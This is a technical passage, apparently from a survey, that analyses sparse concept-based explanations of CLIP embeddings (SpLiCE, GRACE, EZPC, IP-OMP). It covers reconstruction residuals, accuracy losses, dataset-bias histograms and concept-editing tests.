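GRACE reproduces the original model's predictions better than SpLiCE does on every test, but its lead in task scores is less consistent. On EgoMCQ, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points (35.4% against 34.6%) when all five clips come from the same video, and SpLiCE scores slightly higher on Charades-Ego. GRACE was trained on footage from Ego4D, which also supplied the clips for EgoMCQ but not for Charades-Ego. For the ImageNet test, GRACE was trained on ImageNet images and their class labels, whereas SpLiCE uses no labels.

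Two other datasets provide a cleaner test because GRACE was not trained on either. On photographs of flowers, agreement was 41.8% for GRACE and 26.1% for SpLiCE, and on photographs of food it was 66.8% and 51.8%. These gaps are as large as those on familiar data, so the mapping seems to transfer. Peirone and colleagues also trained the mapping on some of ImageNet's classes and tested it on others, choosing the split so that the two groups shared as few concepts as possible. The results stayed close to those of a version trained on all classes.

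The researchers then tested whether the codes separate different kinds of activity. They trained linear classifiers to predict the activity from the concept weights, with a penalty that favours using few concepts. Classifiers trained on SpLiCE's codes used 633 concepts and had an average precision of 86.1%, while those trained on GRACE's used only 28 but had an average precision of 73.3%. Leaving out the loss term that uses activity labels barely changed GRACE's result, so the labels don't explain it. A stricter penalty would also have reduced the number of concepts for SpLiCE, with some loss of accuracy, so a comparison at equal accuracy would be more convincing.

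Deleting concepts also affects the two methods differently. In several examples, Peirone and colleagues set the largest weight in a video's code to zero and compared the video with a similar one again. The similarity fell sharply with SpLiCE and hardly changed with GRACE. They interpret this as robustness, which is reasonable if the goal is to compare videos and the deleted weight represents an error in detecting a concept. It is less clearly a benefit for someone who wants to know why a model made a prediction, because naming the top concept explains little if deleting it has almost no effect.

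### Projecting a zero-shot prediction

EZPC, a method from the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, applies a learned mapping to zero-shot classification. It learns a projection into a space of concepts and uses it to explain CLIP's predictions. The appeal of such a projection is that it can split up the score itself. Suppose that a matrix P has one row per concept and maps both the image embedding x and the text embedding t of a class name. The score then becomes a sum with one term per concept:

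(Px) · (Pt) = Σₖ (Px)ₖ (Pt)ₖ

"Stripes" would contribute a lot to the score for "tiger" if both the picture and the word have large values for it. If the projection P preserves dot products, the contributions from all the concepts add up to CLIP's own score, x · t. But this condition doesn't determine what the rows of P mean. Rotating the concept space changes the individual terms without changing their total, so a projection could reproduce CLIP's scores while its row for "stripes" responded to something else. Training therefore also has to tie each row to the text of its concept.

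### Directions without names

The 2025 statistical framework of Zhao and colleagues learns directions from image embeddings, rotates them, and only then names them. The rotation makes the code easier to read without reducing fidelity, because the rotated directions span the same space as the original ones and can rebuild exactly the same vectors. All the reconstruction error comes from the choice of how many directions to keep. The names carry the same risk as GPT-5's description of the polar bear.

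Sparse autoencoders are a more flexible way to learn directions, and researchers have applied them to CLIP and many language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network in which an encoder turns x into a code z and a decoder multiplies z by a dictionary D to rebuild x. Training usually minimises the same kind of objective as the lasso, but adjusts D as well as z. Developers usually give the dictionary many more atoms than the embedding has dimensions, in the hope that each atom will represent one thing.

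Unlike text atoms, learned atoms have no modality gap and aren't limited to what people write in captions, so they can represent a texture or a camera angle that has no common name. Computing a code is also fast, because the encoder replaces the search. But someone has to work out afterwards what each atom means, by looking at the images that activate it most or by asking a language model to. Sukrut Rao and colleagues automated this for CLIP in 2024. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings and names each atom after the closest word in a vocabulary.

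Peirone and colleagues argue that naming atoms afterwards postpones the problem of interpretation, and that the labels can be too broad or too simple. They also doubt that classifiers built on autoencoder features do more than match simple baselines, citing work by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues on whether such classifiers cope better with scarce or noisy data. Finally, they cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This finding matters more for explanations, because if retraining changes the concepts, a list of concepts for an image partly describes the training run.

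A fixed text dictionary avoids this problem because the atom for "umbrella" is always CLIP's embedding of that word. However, SpLiCE's codes still depend on the vocabulary and the sparsity penalty, so they aren't unique either.

### Fidelity against meaning

Peirone and colleagues measured the trade-off between fidelity and meaning. They trained four versions of GRACE, all with the 700-concept vocabulary. The versions differ in what they may do to the text embeddings before rebuilding the image embedding. Agreement on EgoMCQ measures how faithful the reconstruction is to the original model, and correlation on ConVisBench measures how well the weights match human judgement.

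| Change to the text embeddings | Agreement on EgoMCQ | Correlation on ConVisBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Orthogonal matrix (GRACE) | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Any linear map | 79.9 | 48.3 |
| Small neural network | 80.4 | 47.9 |

The two measures rank the versions in opposite orders. With fixed text embeddings, a good reconstruction requires suitable concepts, so the weights have to be meaningful. A flexible map can compensate for badly chosen concepts by changing what they stand for. The orthogonal matrix is a good compromise because it gains 10.8 of the 13.3 available points of fidelity and loses about half as much correlation as the neural network does.

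The compromise still makes the weights less direct. In SpLiCE, a weight of 0.1 on "umbrella" means that the reconstruction contains 0.1 times the centred embedding of the word. In GRACE, it contains 0.1 times a rotated version of that embedding. Any rotation preserves the angles between concepts, so "umbrella" stays close to "parasol" and far from "tractor" even if the rotation moves "umbrella" to where CLIP normally puts pictures of tractors. Preserving the angles is therefore not enough to tie the weights to their words. The first step of the method does this by comparing the image with the text embeddings before any rotation.

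The concepts GRACE associates with a class can be only loosely related to it. In an analysis of ImageNet classes, "casio g" was among the strongest concepts for the digital watch, but also for the cassette player and the oscilloscope. "Tokyo" was the strongest for the rickshaw. Peirone and colleagues see these as signs of bias in the data, and they may be right, since all three devices can have electronic displays. They also acknowledge that the correlation with human ratings doesn't establish that the concepts cause the model's predictions.

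## What the residual holds and what dropping it costs

A classifier that ignores r can lose most of an image's embedding and still give the same answer, or lose very little and give a different one. The outcome depends on the direction of r. Zero-shot classification scores a class by the dot product of x with the class's text embedding, and a linear probe uses a learned weight vector instead. Call either of these vectors c. Substituting x = Dz + r gives

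c · x = c · Dz + c · r

The first term comes from the concepts and the second from the residual. A classifier only compares scores, so the choice between two classes with vectors a and b depends on the difference

(a − b) · x = (a − b) · Dz + (a − b) · r

Dropping the residual r reverses the choice when the residual's term has the opposite sign to the concepts' term and is larger in absolute value. The residual's term equals ‖a − b‖ ‖r‖ times the cosine of the angle between r and a − b. This term is zero when r is at right angles to a − b, however long r is.

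In an invented example with three dimensions, the class vectors are (0.8, −0.6, 0) for "husky" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "wolf". Two photographs have these decompositions:

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction Dz | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.98, 0, 0) |
| Residual r | (0, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.2, 0) |
| Share of squared length in r | 64% | 4% |
| Husky score from Dz, from r | 0.48, 0 | 0.784, −0.12 |
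| Wolf score from Dz, from r | 0.36, 0 | 0.588, 0.16 |
| Prediction from x | Husky | Wolf |
| Prediction from Dz alone | Husky | Husky |

The first residual is sixteen times as large by squared length, but only the second one changes the prediction.

### A fit no better than random vectors

Bhalla and colleagues compared SpLiCE's dictionary of words with two alternatives, each with 15,000 atoms. One consisted of random vectors drawn from a 512-dimensional Gaussian distribution and scaled to length 1. The other consisted of atoms learned to best reconstruct MSCOCO embeddings from sparse codes, with separate dictionaries for images and captions.

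The words often reconstructed image embeddings no better than the random vectors, as measured by cosine similarity. Yet zero-shot accuracy was far higher with words than with the random vectors or the dictionary learned from images. The paper plots both results without giving numerical values. Results were similar for a version of CLIP with a different image encoder and a vocabulary of 10,000 single words. Words were also best for matching MSCOCO images with captions when few concepts were used per image. With more than 30 concepts per image, the learned dictionary was slightly better at finding the right image for a caption.

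Matching a random dictionary is a better result than it sounds, because with 15,000 vectors to choose from, some will partly align with x by chance. The dot product of a random atom with x has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044, and the largest of 15,000 such values is typically around 0.17. The best single atom therefore covers about 3% of the squared length of x. Ten atoms cover roughly a quarter at best, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5. This estimate holds for any image, since random atoms favour no direction.

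The score split explains the difference in accuracy. SpLiCE's atoms are text embeddings, and so are the class vectors in zero-shot classification. At the lasso's solution, no atom has a dot product with the residual r greater than λ. If the dictionary contains a word whose embedding is close to a class vector, this limit also restricts how much of that class the residual can contain. A random dictionary sets the same limit on 15,000 directions unrelated to the classes, so its errors affect the class scores at random.

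However, the limit is loose at the λ values of 0.2 to 0.3 that Bhalla and colleagues used, and it applies only to positive dot products. The residual can still point strongly away from a word, because SpLiCE can't correct for that without negative weights.

### Whether the residual is noise

Bhalla and colleagues instead believe that CLIP encodes both the meaning of an image and non-semantic "noise", and that SpLiCE rebuilds only the meaning. That would explain why they found low cosine similarity but good accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also label the residual "noise" in their illustration of the cat.

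The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the residual matters little for choosing between the classes tested. Zero-shot accuracy depends only on the directions that separate those classes, so the residual could encode the number of animals or the camera's position without affecting accuracy. Training a probe on the residual alone would test more directly what it contains. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on original and rebuilt embeddings, but not on residuals.

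Results on ImageNet are also evidence against the noise interpretation. In a test by Peirone and colleagues, using SpLiCE's reconstructions, which leave out r, lowered accuracy by 19 points and changed CLIP's answer for about half of the photographs. If r held no information about the class, dropping it would remove random variation from the scores, and accuracy wouldn't normally fall.

A statistical test by Zhao and colleagues could help to settle whether the residual is noise. They reason that meaningful concepts make embeddings favour some directions over others, whereas pure noise looks the same from every direction. The test has three steps:

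1. Compute the main directions of variation in a set of embeddings, and record each image's position along them.
2. Measure how far these positions depart from a bell curve, or how sparse a rotation can make them.
3. Rotate each image's positions by a different random rotation, measure again, and repeat to see what values would occur without any favoured directions.

The real values were far outside the range of the rotated ones for ImageNet photographs, but not for images of random pixels, where the two measures gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.81. Zhao and colleagues ran the test on whole embeddings, but it would work equally well on residuals. Finding favoured directions there would rule out featureless noise, but it would not prove that the residual is meaningful, since blur and lighting can also produce favoured directions.

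Whether something counts as noise also depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt CLIP embeddings from 50 learned directions, discarding the rest, and measured zero-shot accuracy again. Accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.5%, on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds. It fell from 81.2% to 78.1% for hair color in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. On iWildCam, which has 182 categories of animals photographed by camera traps, it fell by more than a third, from an already poor 6.2% to 3.8%.

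### Words missing from the dictionary

Missing vocabulary explains some of the loss. The accuracy that Bhalla and colleagues gained by adding ImageNet's class names must have come from information that had been left in the residual because the vocabulary had no suitable atom for it. Conversely, when Peirone and colleagues cut GRACE's vocabulary from 2,139 concepts to 79, its correlation with human judgements of video similarity fell from 56.3 to 42.1.

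Zhao and colleagues make the argument about vocabulary mathematically. Suppose that the columns of a matrix C are the true concepts behind a set of embeddings, and that the rows of Z are the images' true codes. The embeddings are then the rows of ZCᵀ. Let δ be the smallest possible distance between C and any matrix whose columns are combinations of atoms in D. If the dictionary can't express the true concepts, δ is greater than zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that

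total reconstruction error ≥ σ(Z) δ

where the error is the square root of the sum of all squared residual lengths, and σ(Z) is the smallest singular value of Z. This value is large if every true concept varies substantially and independently across the images. No choice of weights can avoid the error, because the missing directions are absent from the dictionary.

The theorem concerns reconstruction, so it doesn't show that accuracy has to fall. It also doesn't apply to a dictionary as large as SpLiCE's. The definition of δ allows combinations of any number of atoms with weights of either sign, and 15,000 word embeddings almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, which would make both δ and the bound zero.

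The atoms can still reproduce x exactly without negative weights. SpLiCE subtracts the average concept, so the centred concept vectors add up to zero before rescaling. Some combination of the atoms with only positive weights is therefore zero. Adding a large enough multiple of that combination to any signed code that reproduces x exactly makes every weight positive and leaves the sum unchanged. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most 512 of the atoms are needed.

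SpLiCE's vocabulary can express any image embedding, but not with a short list of relevant words. The theorem's bound does apply when a dictionary has fewer atoms than dimensions, as is common when someone restricts the concepts to a single task.

Inaccurate atoms can cause losses too. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* studies an ideal case for IP-OMP in which x is an exact sum of k orthogonal atoms. It proves that moving each atom by at most a small distance ε can raise the squared prediction error by at least

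81(k − 1)ε²γ² / 200

where γ is the smallest absolute weight. For an embedding of length 1 made of ten equally weighted concepts, moving each atom by up to 0.1 gives a guaranteed increase of only about 0.004. The result shows that inaccurate atoms can do harm, but the bound is far too small to account for residuals that hold half of an embedding.

### What a caption leaves out

Image and text embeddings may still differ in geometry after centring. Peirone and colleagues claim that this difference prevents a full reconstruction, which is plausible for codes short enough for a person to read but not strictly true if the dictionary spans the space.

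Even if a dictionary contained a human description of the exact picture as an atom, that atom alone would typically leave well over half of the image embedding's squared length in the residual. The best evidence for this is a remark in an appendix by Bhalla and colleagues that MSCOCO images are less similar on average to their own captions than concepts are to their negations, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 after centring. An image with a similarity of 0.61 to its caption would have only 37% of its squared length (0.61²) in the caption's direction, and the average image's similarity is lower.

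Captions are incomplete, so more words would reduce the residual. But a short code of single words is also incomplete, and it lacks the sentence structure of a caption. The size of the remainder suggests that much of r is either visual detail that people don't mention or a difference between the two encoders, but average similarities can't separate these explanations.

### Relations between objects

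A list of words can't express some information, whatever the vocabulary. For example, "dog", "cat" and "chasing" describe both a picture of a dog chasing a cat and a picture of a cat chasing a dog. If CLIP gives the two pictures different embeddings, the difference has to appear either in the words' weights, which have no natural way to represent it, or in the residual.

How much relational information is lost by dropping the residual depends on how well CLIP represents relations. Bhalla and colleagues cite 2022 work by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who found that vision-language models often behave like bags of words, largely ignoring order and relations. If this is true of CLIP, a sum of words suits it quite well, relations account for little of the residual, and their absence from the decomposition is mostly due to the embedding itself.

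The codes consist mostly of nouns. When Bhalla and colleagues sorted the concepts by part of speech on several datasets, verbs and adjectives appeared far less often and with smaller weights. They suggest that nouns carry much of this information, since "lemon" already implies "yellow" and "fruit". But a noun implies only an object's typical properties, not what a particular object is doing.

Retrieval is a harder test of such details, because many captions mention the same objects. In an MSCOCO test by Peirone and colleagues, the original CLIP embeddings ranked the right caption first for 51.9% of images, compared with 32.3% for SpLiCE's reconstructions. The right caption was in the top ten for 90.2% of images with the original embeddings and 76.4% with the reconstructions. The reconstructions therefore keep most of the information needed to find a roughly suitable caption, but lose much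 of the detail that distinguishes the right one. The missing details could be relations, colors, numbers or unusual objects.

### Accuracy at readable and unreadable lengths

Bhalla and colleagues report zero-shot accuracy for codes of 20 to 35 concepts on four datasets:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 (ten broad classes) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
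| VOC2007 (everyday objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Bhalla and colleagues call this a minor drop, which is fair for SUN397 and STL10. On VOC2007, however, the error rate more than doubles, from 8% to 17%. The right baseline here is the 0.92 they measured for CLIP in their own test. Their table also lists the 0.83 that CLIP's developers published, which equals SpLiCE's score. VOC2007 photographs often contain several objects, so a short code may leave out the concept that determines the label.

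The losses on ImageNet are much larger. Peirone and colleagues measured a fall of 19 points, and the comparison by Gordon and colleagues implies losses of 26 and 27 points for two sizes of CLIP. The score split suggests that r matters more when classes are similar. An airplane and a horse have very different class vectors, and common words capture that difference well. Two species of duck have similar class vectors, so the concepts contribute little to the difference in their scores, and even a small contribution from r can decide the prediction.

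With 512 concepts, the cost disappears:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE, 512 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 0.552 | 0.552 |

This recovery is weak evidence that the words capture CLIP's meaning, because 512 atoms from this dictionary can reproduce any embedding exactly, as shown above, and a random dictionary of the same size could almost certainly do so too. A list of 512 concepts is no easier to read than the 512 numbers it replaces. Only the results for short codes show what the choice of words contributes.

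The slight gains over CLIP may come from how SpLiCE restores the image mean. It adds the mean to a centred part of length 1, but in an original embedding that part is typically only about 0.84 long. This gives the image's own content slightly more influence on the class scores.

### Probe scores that aren't ordinary accuracy

Bhalla and colleagues also report linear-probe scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on CIFAR100, which look like near-perfect classification. A probe trained on SpLiCE's embeddings scored 0.95 whether the codes had 3, 6, 23 or 117 concepts. A probe trained on the original embeddings scored 0.97 on those embeddings and 0.96 on reconstructions from three concepts.

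The paper doesn't name the metric, but it is unlikely to be accuracy across the 100 classes. Zero-shot accuracy with the same CLIP model was 0.750, and three words per image could hardly support 95%. It would also be strange for 114 additional concepts to make no difference. The figures may come from a more lenient measure. Whatever the metric is, it barely changes without the residual, but the figures shouldn't be compared with the zero-shot accuracies above.

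### Training a classifier on the code

IP-OMP's classifier learns from z directly, so Dz doesn't have to resemble x. The classifier can learn that an odd combination of concepts usually indicates a certain class, but it can't recover information that is only in r.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested IP-OMP on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the scene dataset Places365, and CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species. They plot accuracy against the number of concepts but don't print the values. One baseline was V-IP, an earlier version of information pursuit that trains a neural network to choose the questions. IP-OMP had the better overall balance of accuracy and explanation length on three datasets, was about equal to V-IP on CIFAR-100, and did worse on CUB-200. Its lead was clearest for very short explanations. IP-OMP uses the image to choose its first concept, while V-IP starts with the same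 question for every image.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared IP-OMP with the label-free concept bottleneck model, which scores every concept separately. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, IP-OMP reached similar accuracy with much shorter explanations. They call it competitive on ImageNet, but its results were again poor on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. The explanation lengths aren't strictly comparable, because they counted concepts in the image's code for IP-OMP and non-zero classifier weights per class for the bottleneck model. The poor results on birds fit the pattern in SpLiCE's losses, since the classes are very similar and the details that distinguish them are hard to describe in a few common words.

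Changing the atoms can also reduce the loss. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* attributes part of the accuracy gap between information pursuit and black-box classifiers to hand-made dictionaries. It narrows the gap by alternating between choosing concepts with the dictionary fixed and adjusting the dictionary to improve classification. *Constrained Concept Refinement* also adjusts the atoms, but keeps each within a distance ρ of its original text embedding. It reports higher accuracy than both IP-OMP and the label-free bottleneck on every dataset tested except CUB-200.

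In both methods, Dz captures information that would otherwise have stayed in r, but this means the atom labelled "stripes" is no longer CLIP's embedding of that word. When the distance ρ is zero, every atom keeps its original meaning, and as ρ grows, the labels become less reliable. Limiting ρ is useful, but a small shift can still matter if it points towards a class.

### Drop it, report it or model it

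When a classifier drops r, users can check the entire calculation from the code to the prediction. They can see which concepts decided the result and compare them with the picture. Every term in the score is named, although this doesn't prove that a weight on "stripes" came from stripes. The loss in accuracy from dropping r ranges from zero on STL10 to more than 25 points on ImageNet.

Reporting the residual doesn't reduce accuracy, because the original classifier still makes the prediction from x. The explanation lists each concept's contribution to the score, along with the residual's contribution, c · r. For the second photograph in the example, the concepts contribute 0.196 towards "husky" and the residual contributes 0.28 towards "wolf", so the classifier predicts "wolf" by a margin of 0.084. Users can see that the named concepts don't support the prediction and treat it with caution,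 but they can't see what in the residual was responsible.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SpLiCE can either explain CLIP's embeddings after the fact or replace them. If it only explains them, reporting c · r is important, since a list of sensible concepts can look convincing even when something else determined the answer. With the lasso, it is best to refit the chosen weights by least squares first, because otherwise the report will understate how much the concepts contributed.

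A third design gives the residual its own predictor and adds the two scores:

score = w · z + v · r + constant

Here w and v are weight vectors learned for each class. An ordinary linear probe is the special case where v = c and each concept's weight in w is the dot product of c with that concept's atom. This design can therefore represent any linear probe on x, so it doesn't have to lose accuracy. The post-hoc concept bottleneck models that Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced in 2022 similarly use a residual module alongside the concepts.

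*Constrained Concept Refinement* objects that such modules add a black box and so undermine the purpose of explainable AI. This criticism is fair for any prediction that depends on v · r. But users can still see how far the system relies on unnamed information by switching off the residual's predictor and counting how many predictions change.

That check is more useful if developers train w first and then keep it fixed while they train v, because the second predictor then adds only what the concepts could not explain. If both are trained together, v · r may account for part of the prediction that the concepts could have explained. The separation is weaker still if the second predictor receives all of x, because it can then use the same evidence as the concepts without linking it to named concepts. Whether it receives r or x, the second predictor also lets irrelevant or hostile content back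 into the prediction.

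## Reading, testing and editing the explanations

Users can read sparse codes for one image, for a class of images or for a classifier. For one image, they look at the weights in z. For a class, they average the weights over all its images to get a concept histogram. For a linear classifier trained on z, they multiply each weight by the classifier's coefficient for that concept. The score of a class is

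score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + constant

so the product wⱼzⱼ is the contribution of concept j.

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Suppose the code for a monarch butterfly has weights of 0.2 for "orange butterfly", 0.15 for "macro shot" and 0.1 for "lilac flowers", and the classifier's coefficients for the monarch class are 1, 0 and 4. "Lilac flowers" has the smallest weight but contributes 0.4 to the score, twice as much as "orange butterfly", while "macro shot" contributes nothing. To see why the classifier scored monarch above another class, a user has to subtract the other class's coefficients from monarch's, since a concept that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the choice.

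The same arithmetic works for zero-shot classification on SpLiCE's reconstructions, where a concept's coefficient for a class is the dot product of the concept's atom with the class's text embedding. SpLiCE also adds the image mean back to the reconstruction, which adds a constant to each class's score that doesn't come from any concept.

### Reading whole classes

If x = Dz + r for every image, the average embedding equals D times the average code plus the average residual.

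Bhalla and colleagues use histograms to look for biases in image collections, which requires neither a classifier nor labels for the biases. One histogram revealed the purple flowers in ImageNet's pictures of monarch butterflies. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" are among the ten most common concepts for the woman class, while only three of the 50 most common concepts for the man class relate to clothing ("uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel"). The researchers checked the pictures by hand and found women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed, in at least 70 of the woman class's 600 images.

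Seventy images are about 12% of the class, so a concept can rank near the top of a histogram without appearing in most of the images. An average weight of 0.012 could come from a weight of 0.1 in 12% of the images or 0.012 in all of them. The weights in individual images are therefore worth checking as well as the average.

Comparing the concept weights of two groups of images often reveals more than reading one list of concepts. In Waterbirds, the average weight of "bamboo" in the training images was 0.0196 for land birds and 0.0007 for water birds. In the validation and test images, the corresponding averages were 0.010 and 0.008. This matches the dataset's design, which pairs land birds with land backgrounds in the training images and balances the backgrounds elsewhere. In a test on photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the average weights of "convertible" and "yellow" roughly tracked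 the actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars.

These results are good evidence that average codes describe collections of images, because people can check them by counting. Averaging also cancels errors that vary from image to image, though not an error that affects a whole class, such as "doll" for photographs of real people in kimonos. A histogram can show a shortcut that a classifier could learn, such as recognising women by their swimwear, but not whether any classifier has learned it.

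### When a code explains a prediction

A good reconstruction is evidence that a code describes the embedding, but not that the classifier used the code to make its prediction. People often conflate the two claims. CLIP's ordinary zero-shot classifier uses all of x, including the residual r, so a code computed alongside it may omit whatever decided the answer. If a classifier receives only z, it uses the code by construction.

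EZPC, which splits each class score into contributions from concepts, shows how easily the two claims get mixed up. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting explanations faithful by construction. They are faithful to EZPC's own predictions, but the aim is to explain CLIP's. The two models chose the same class for 92.9% of images on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, and for 72.4% on the full ImageNet, so for about 28% of ImageNet images EZPC explains an answer that CLIP didn't give.

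It is also unclear how well EZPC's directions match their names. Training starts with the concepts' text embeddings and adjusts them. Afterwards, the average cosine similarity between a learned direction and the embedding of its own name was 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions keep their meaning, but 0.65 isn't high for this space, because the original embeddings of two different concepts had an average similarity of 0.69. It would be more useful to know whether each direction is closer to its own name than to other names. The adjustment is necessary, since EZPC classified only 1.3% of images from the training classes correctly with the original embeddings, which is close to guessing.

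Some direct evidence suggests that the concept names still fit. In photographs of indigo buntings, the part of the picture that best matched "a blue-gray body" lay on the bird 96.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". But this test covered only one species and two concepts that the researchers chose by hand. EZPC's explanations also include concepts with no obvious connection to the class, such as "a pack of dholes" for the cardinal.

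A short list of the largest contributions can mislead, even when the full set adds up exactly. When Ozdemir and colleagues deleted the ten largest contributions, the predicted class changed for 845 of 5,000 images (16.9%), compared with 70 (1.4%) when they deleted ten random concepts. They regard the gap as evidence that the top concepts cause the predictions, but some gap was inevitable because the ten largest terms in a sum matter more than ten random ones out of 4,751. For someone reading a list of ten concepts, it is more important that 83% of the predictions stayed the same without them. On average, 490 concepts per image made a contribution above 0.01, so a list of ten leaves out much of what supports the prediction.

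Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, tested whether the top concepts alone are enough to reproduce a classifier's predictions. They took three existing concept classifiers for bird species and kept only the five largest coefficients for each class. This changed 49%, 81% and 98% of the classifiers' predictions, respectively. It changed only 0.12% for their own model, as expected, because they train it to use about five concepts per class. A sparse code has the same advantage only if users see all of it. If they see six of 20 concepts, the explanation again leaves out concepts that can change the prediction.

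### Two names for the same content

A complete list of contributions can still be partly arbitrary if two atoms are almost parallel. Take two invented atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.96:

d(couch) = (1, 0, 0)

d(sofa) = (0.96, 0.28, 0)

Let the image embedding be x = (0.49, y, 0.87), where the last coordinate stands for everything else in the picture. Fitting both atoms by least squares gives these weights:

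| y | Couch | Sofa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The embeddings for y = 0 and y = 0.14 have a cosine similarity of 0.99, yet one code contains only "couch" and the other almost only "sofa". If the two atoms were identical, every split of the same total weight between them would give the same reconstruction. With non-negative weights, the lasso penalty would also be the same, so the objective would not determine the split.

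The effect on a prediction depends on the classifier. If its coefficient is 1 for both words, the score stays between 0.49 and 0.51, and only the explanation changes. If its coefficient is 2 for "couch" and 0 for "sofa", the score falls from 0.98 to 0.02. A classifier can learn such uneven coefficients when training penalises large coefficients in a way that favours keeping only one of two similar concepts. Zero-shot classification on the reconstruction is less sensitive, because a class's text embedding has similar dot products with both atoms.

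SpLiCE's pruning removes pairs this similar, so its splits should be less extreme, but they still occur, as with "red umbrella" and "umbrella". Because the totals in the table barely change, a simple remedy may be to group near-synonyms and report their combined contribution, though someone then has to decide which words count as synonyms.

The ambiguity is even greater when a method learns its atoms as well as the weights. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones. They propose testing whether a few learned atoms, combined with non-negative weights, can reproduce concept directions that other models learned with human guidance. This is only a partial check, because people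 name and label only some of what a model represents. The hierarchical method's support precision and recall also rely on an outside reference, the path to the correct class.

### Asking users

Bhalla and colleagues compared SpLiCE with the label-free concept bottleneck model and IP-OMP in a user study on 20 ImageNet photographs. Participants rated the concepts on relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction, and informativeness. At a significance threshold of p = 0.01, they preferred SpLiCE to both alternatives for relevance to the image and for informativeness. The researchers don't claim a significant preference for relevance to the prediction.

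This pattern makes sense because SpLiCE produced its lists without a trained classifier. The lists describe the image, and that is what participants rated more highly. Participants also couldn't see how any of the models reached its answer, so their ratings for relevance to the prediction measure how plausible a list looks. A method that only listed typical properties of the predicted class could score well without examining the classifier.

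The study also used only correct predictions, so it doesn't show whether the lists help people notice mistakes, which is one of the main reasons to want them. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. The result is reasonable evidence that people like SpLiCE's lists, but little evidence about faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model used.

### Removing "glasses" from faces

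Editing tests an explanation more directly. If a weight on "glasses" represents glasses, setting it to zero should make a classifier worse at recognising glasses without affecting its other abilities. Bhalla and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. They set any weight on "eyewear" or "glasses" to zero, then measured how accurately a classifier could recognise glasses and classify gender.

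| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original embeddings | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE after the edit | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe on SpLiCE | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe on SpLiCE after the edit | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The edit affects glasses far more than gender. This is better evidence than a user rating, because it shows that the weights on these words affect the answers they should. Bhalla and colleagues describe the removal as surgical, which fits the zero-shot result, but the probe's error rate on gender rose from 11% to 15%.

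Bhalla and colleagues don't report how many people in the test images wear glasses, so the zero-shot classifier's accuracy of 0.69 after the edit doesn't show whether any information about glasses remained. If half of the people wear them, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The classifier then fell from 38 points above chance to 19, keeping half of its ability, while the probe kept about a quarter. But if only one person in ten wears glasses, a program that answered "no glasses" at random for 74% of the pictures would also score 0.69, so the edited classifier might have no information about glasses left. Always answering "no" would then score 0.90, which is better than the unedited SpLiCE classifier. Averaging the accuracy for people with glasses and the accuracy for people without them would solve this problem, since random guessing then always scores 0.5.

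If some information did remain, near-synonyms such as "sunglasses" or "spectacles" are a likely source, since they can hold part of the weight, as "sofa" did in the earlier example. The timing of the edit also matters, because setting a weight to zero after the fit leaves the other weights unchanged, while deleting the atom before the fit would let similar words take over its share.

The probe's result also shows little about what a new classifier could learn. Bhalla and colleagues note that setting a concept's weight to zero is equivalent to setting its coefficients in the probe to zero, but this holds only if nobody retrains the probe. A new probe could learn to infer glasses from the remaining concepts, so training one on the edited codes would be a stricter test of removal.

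### Replacing the concepts with random words

Classifiers that use concepts often have high accuracy, but this can be very weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2023 study by An Yan and colleagues, in which classifiers using randomly chosen concepts came close to the accuracy of those using carefully chosen ones as the number of concepts grew.

The explanation is simple algebra. Suppose that a model computes m concept scores as Gx, where G is a matrix with one row per concept, and that a linear classifier then applies coefficients a to the scores. The result is

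a · Gx = (Gᵀa) · x

which is just a linear probe on x with weight vector Gᵀa. If G has at least as many independent rows as x has coordinates, some choice of a reproduces any linear probe exactly, whatever the rows stand for. For 512-dimensional embeddings, 512 random directions are enough.

With fewer random rows, the match is approximate. Let w be the weight vector of the probe to imitate and d the number of coordinates in x. On average, m random directions capture a share m/d of the squared length of w. If v is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction, the expected squared error is therefore at most

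v (1 − m/d) ‖w‖²

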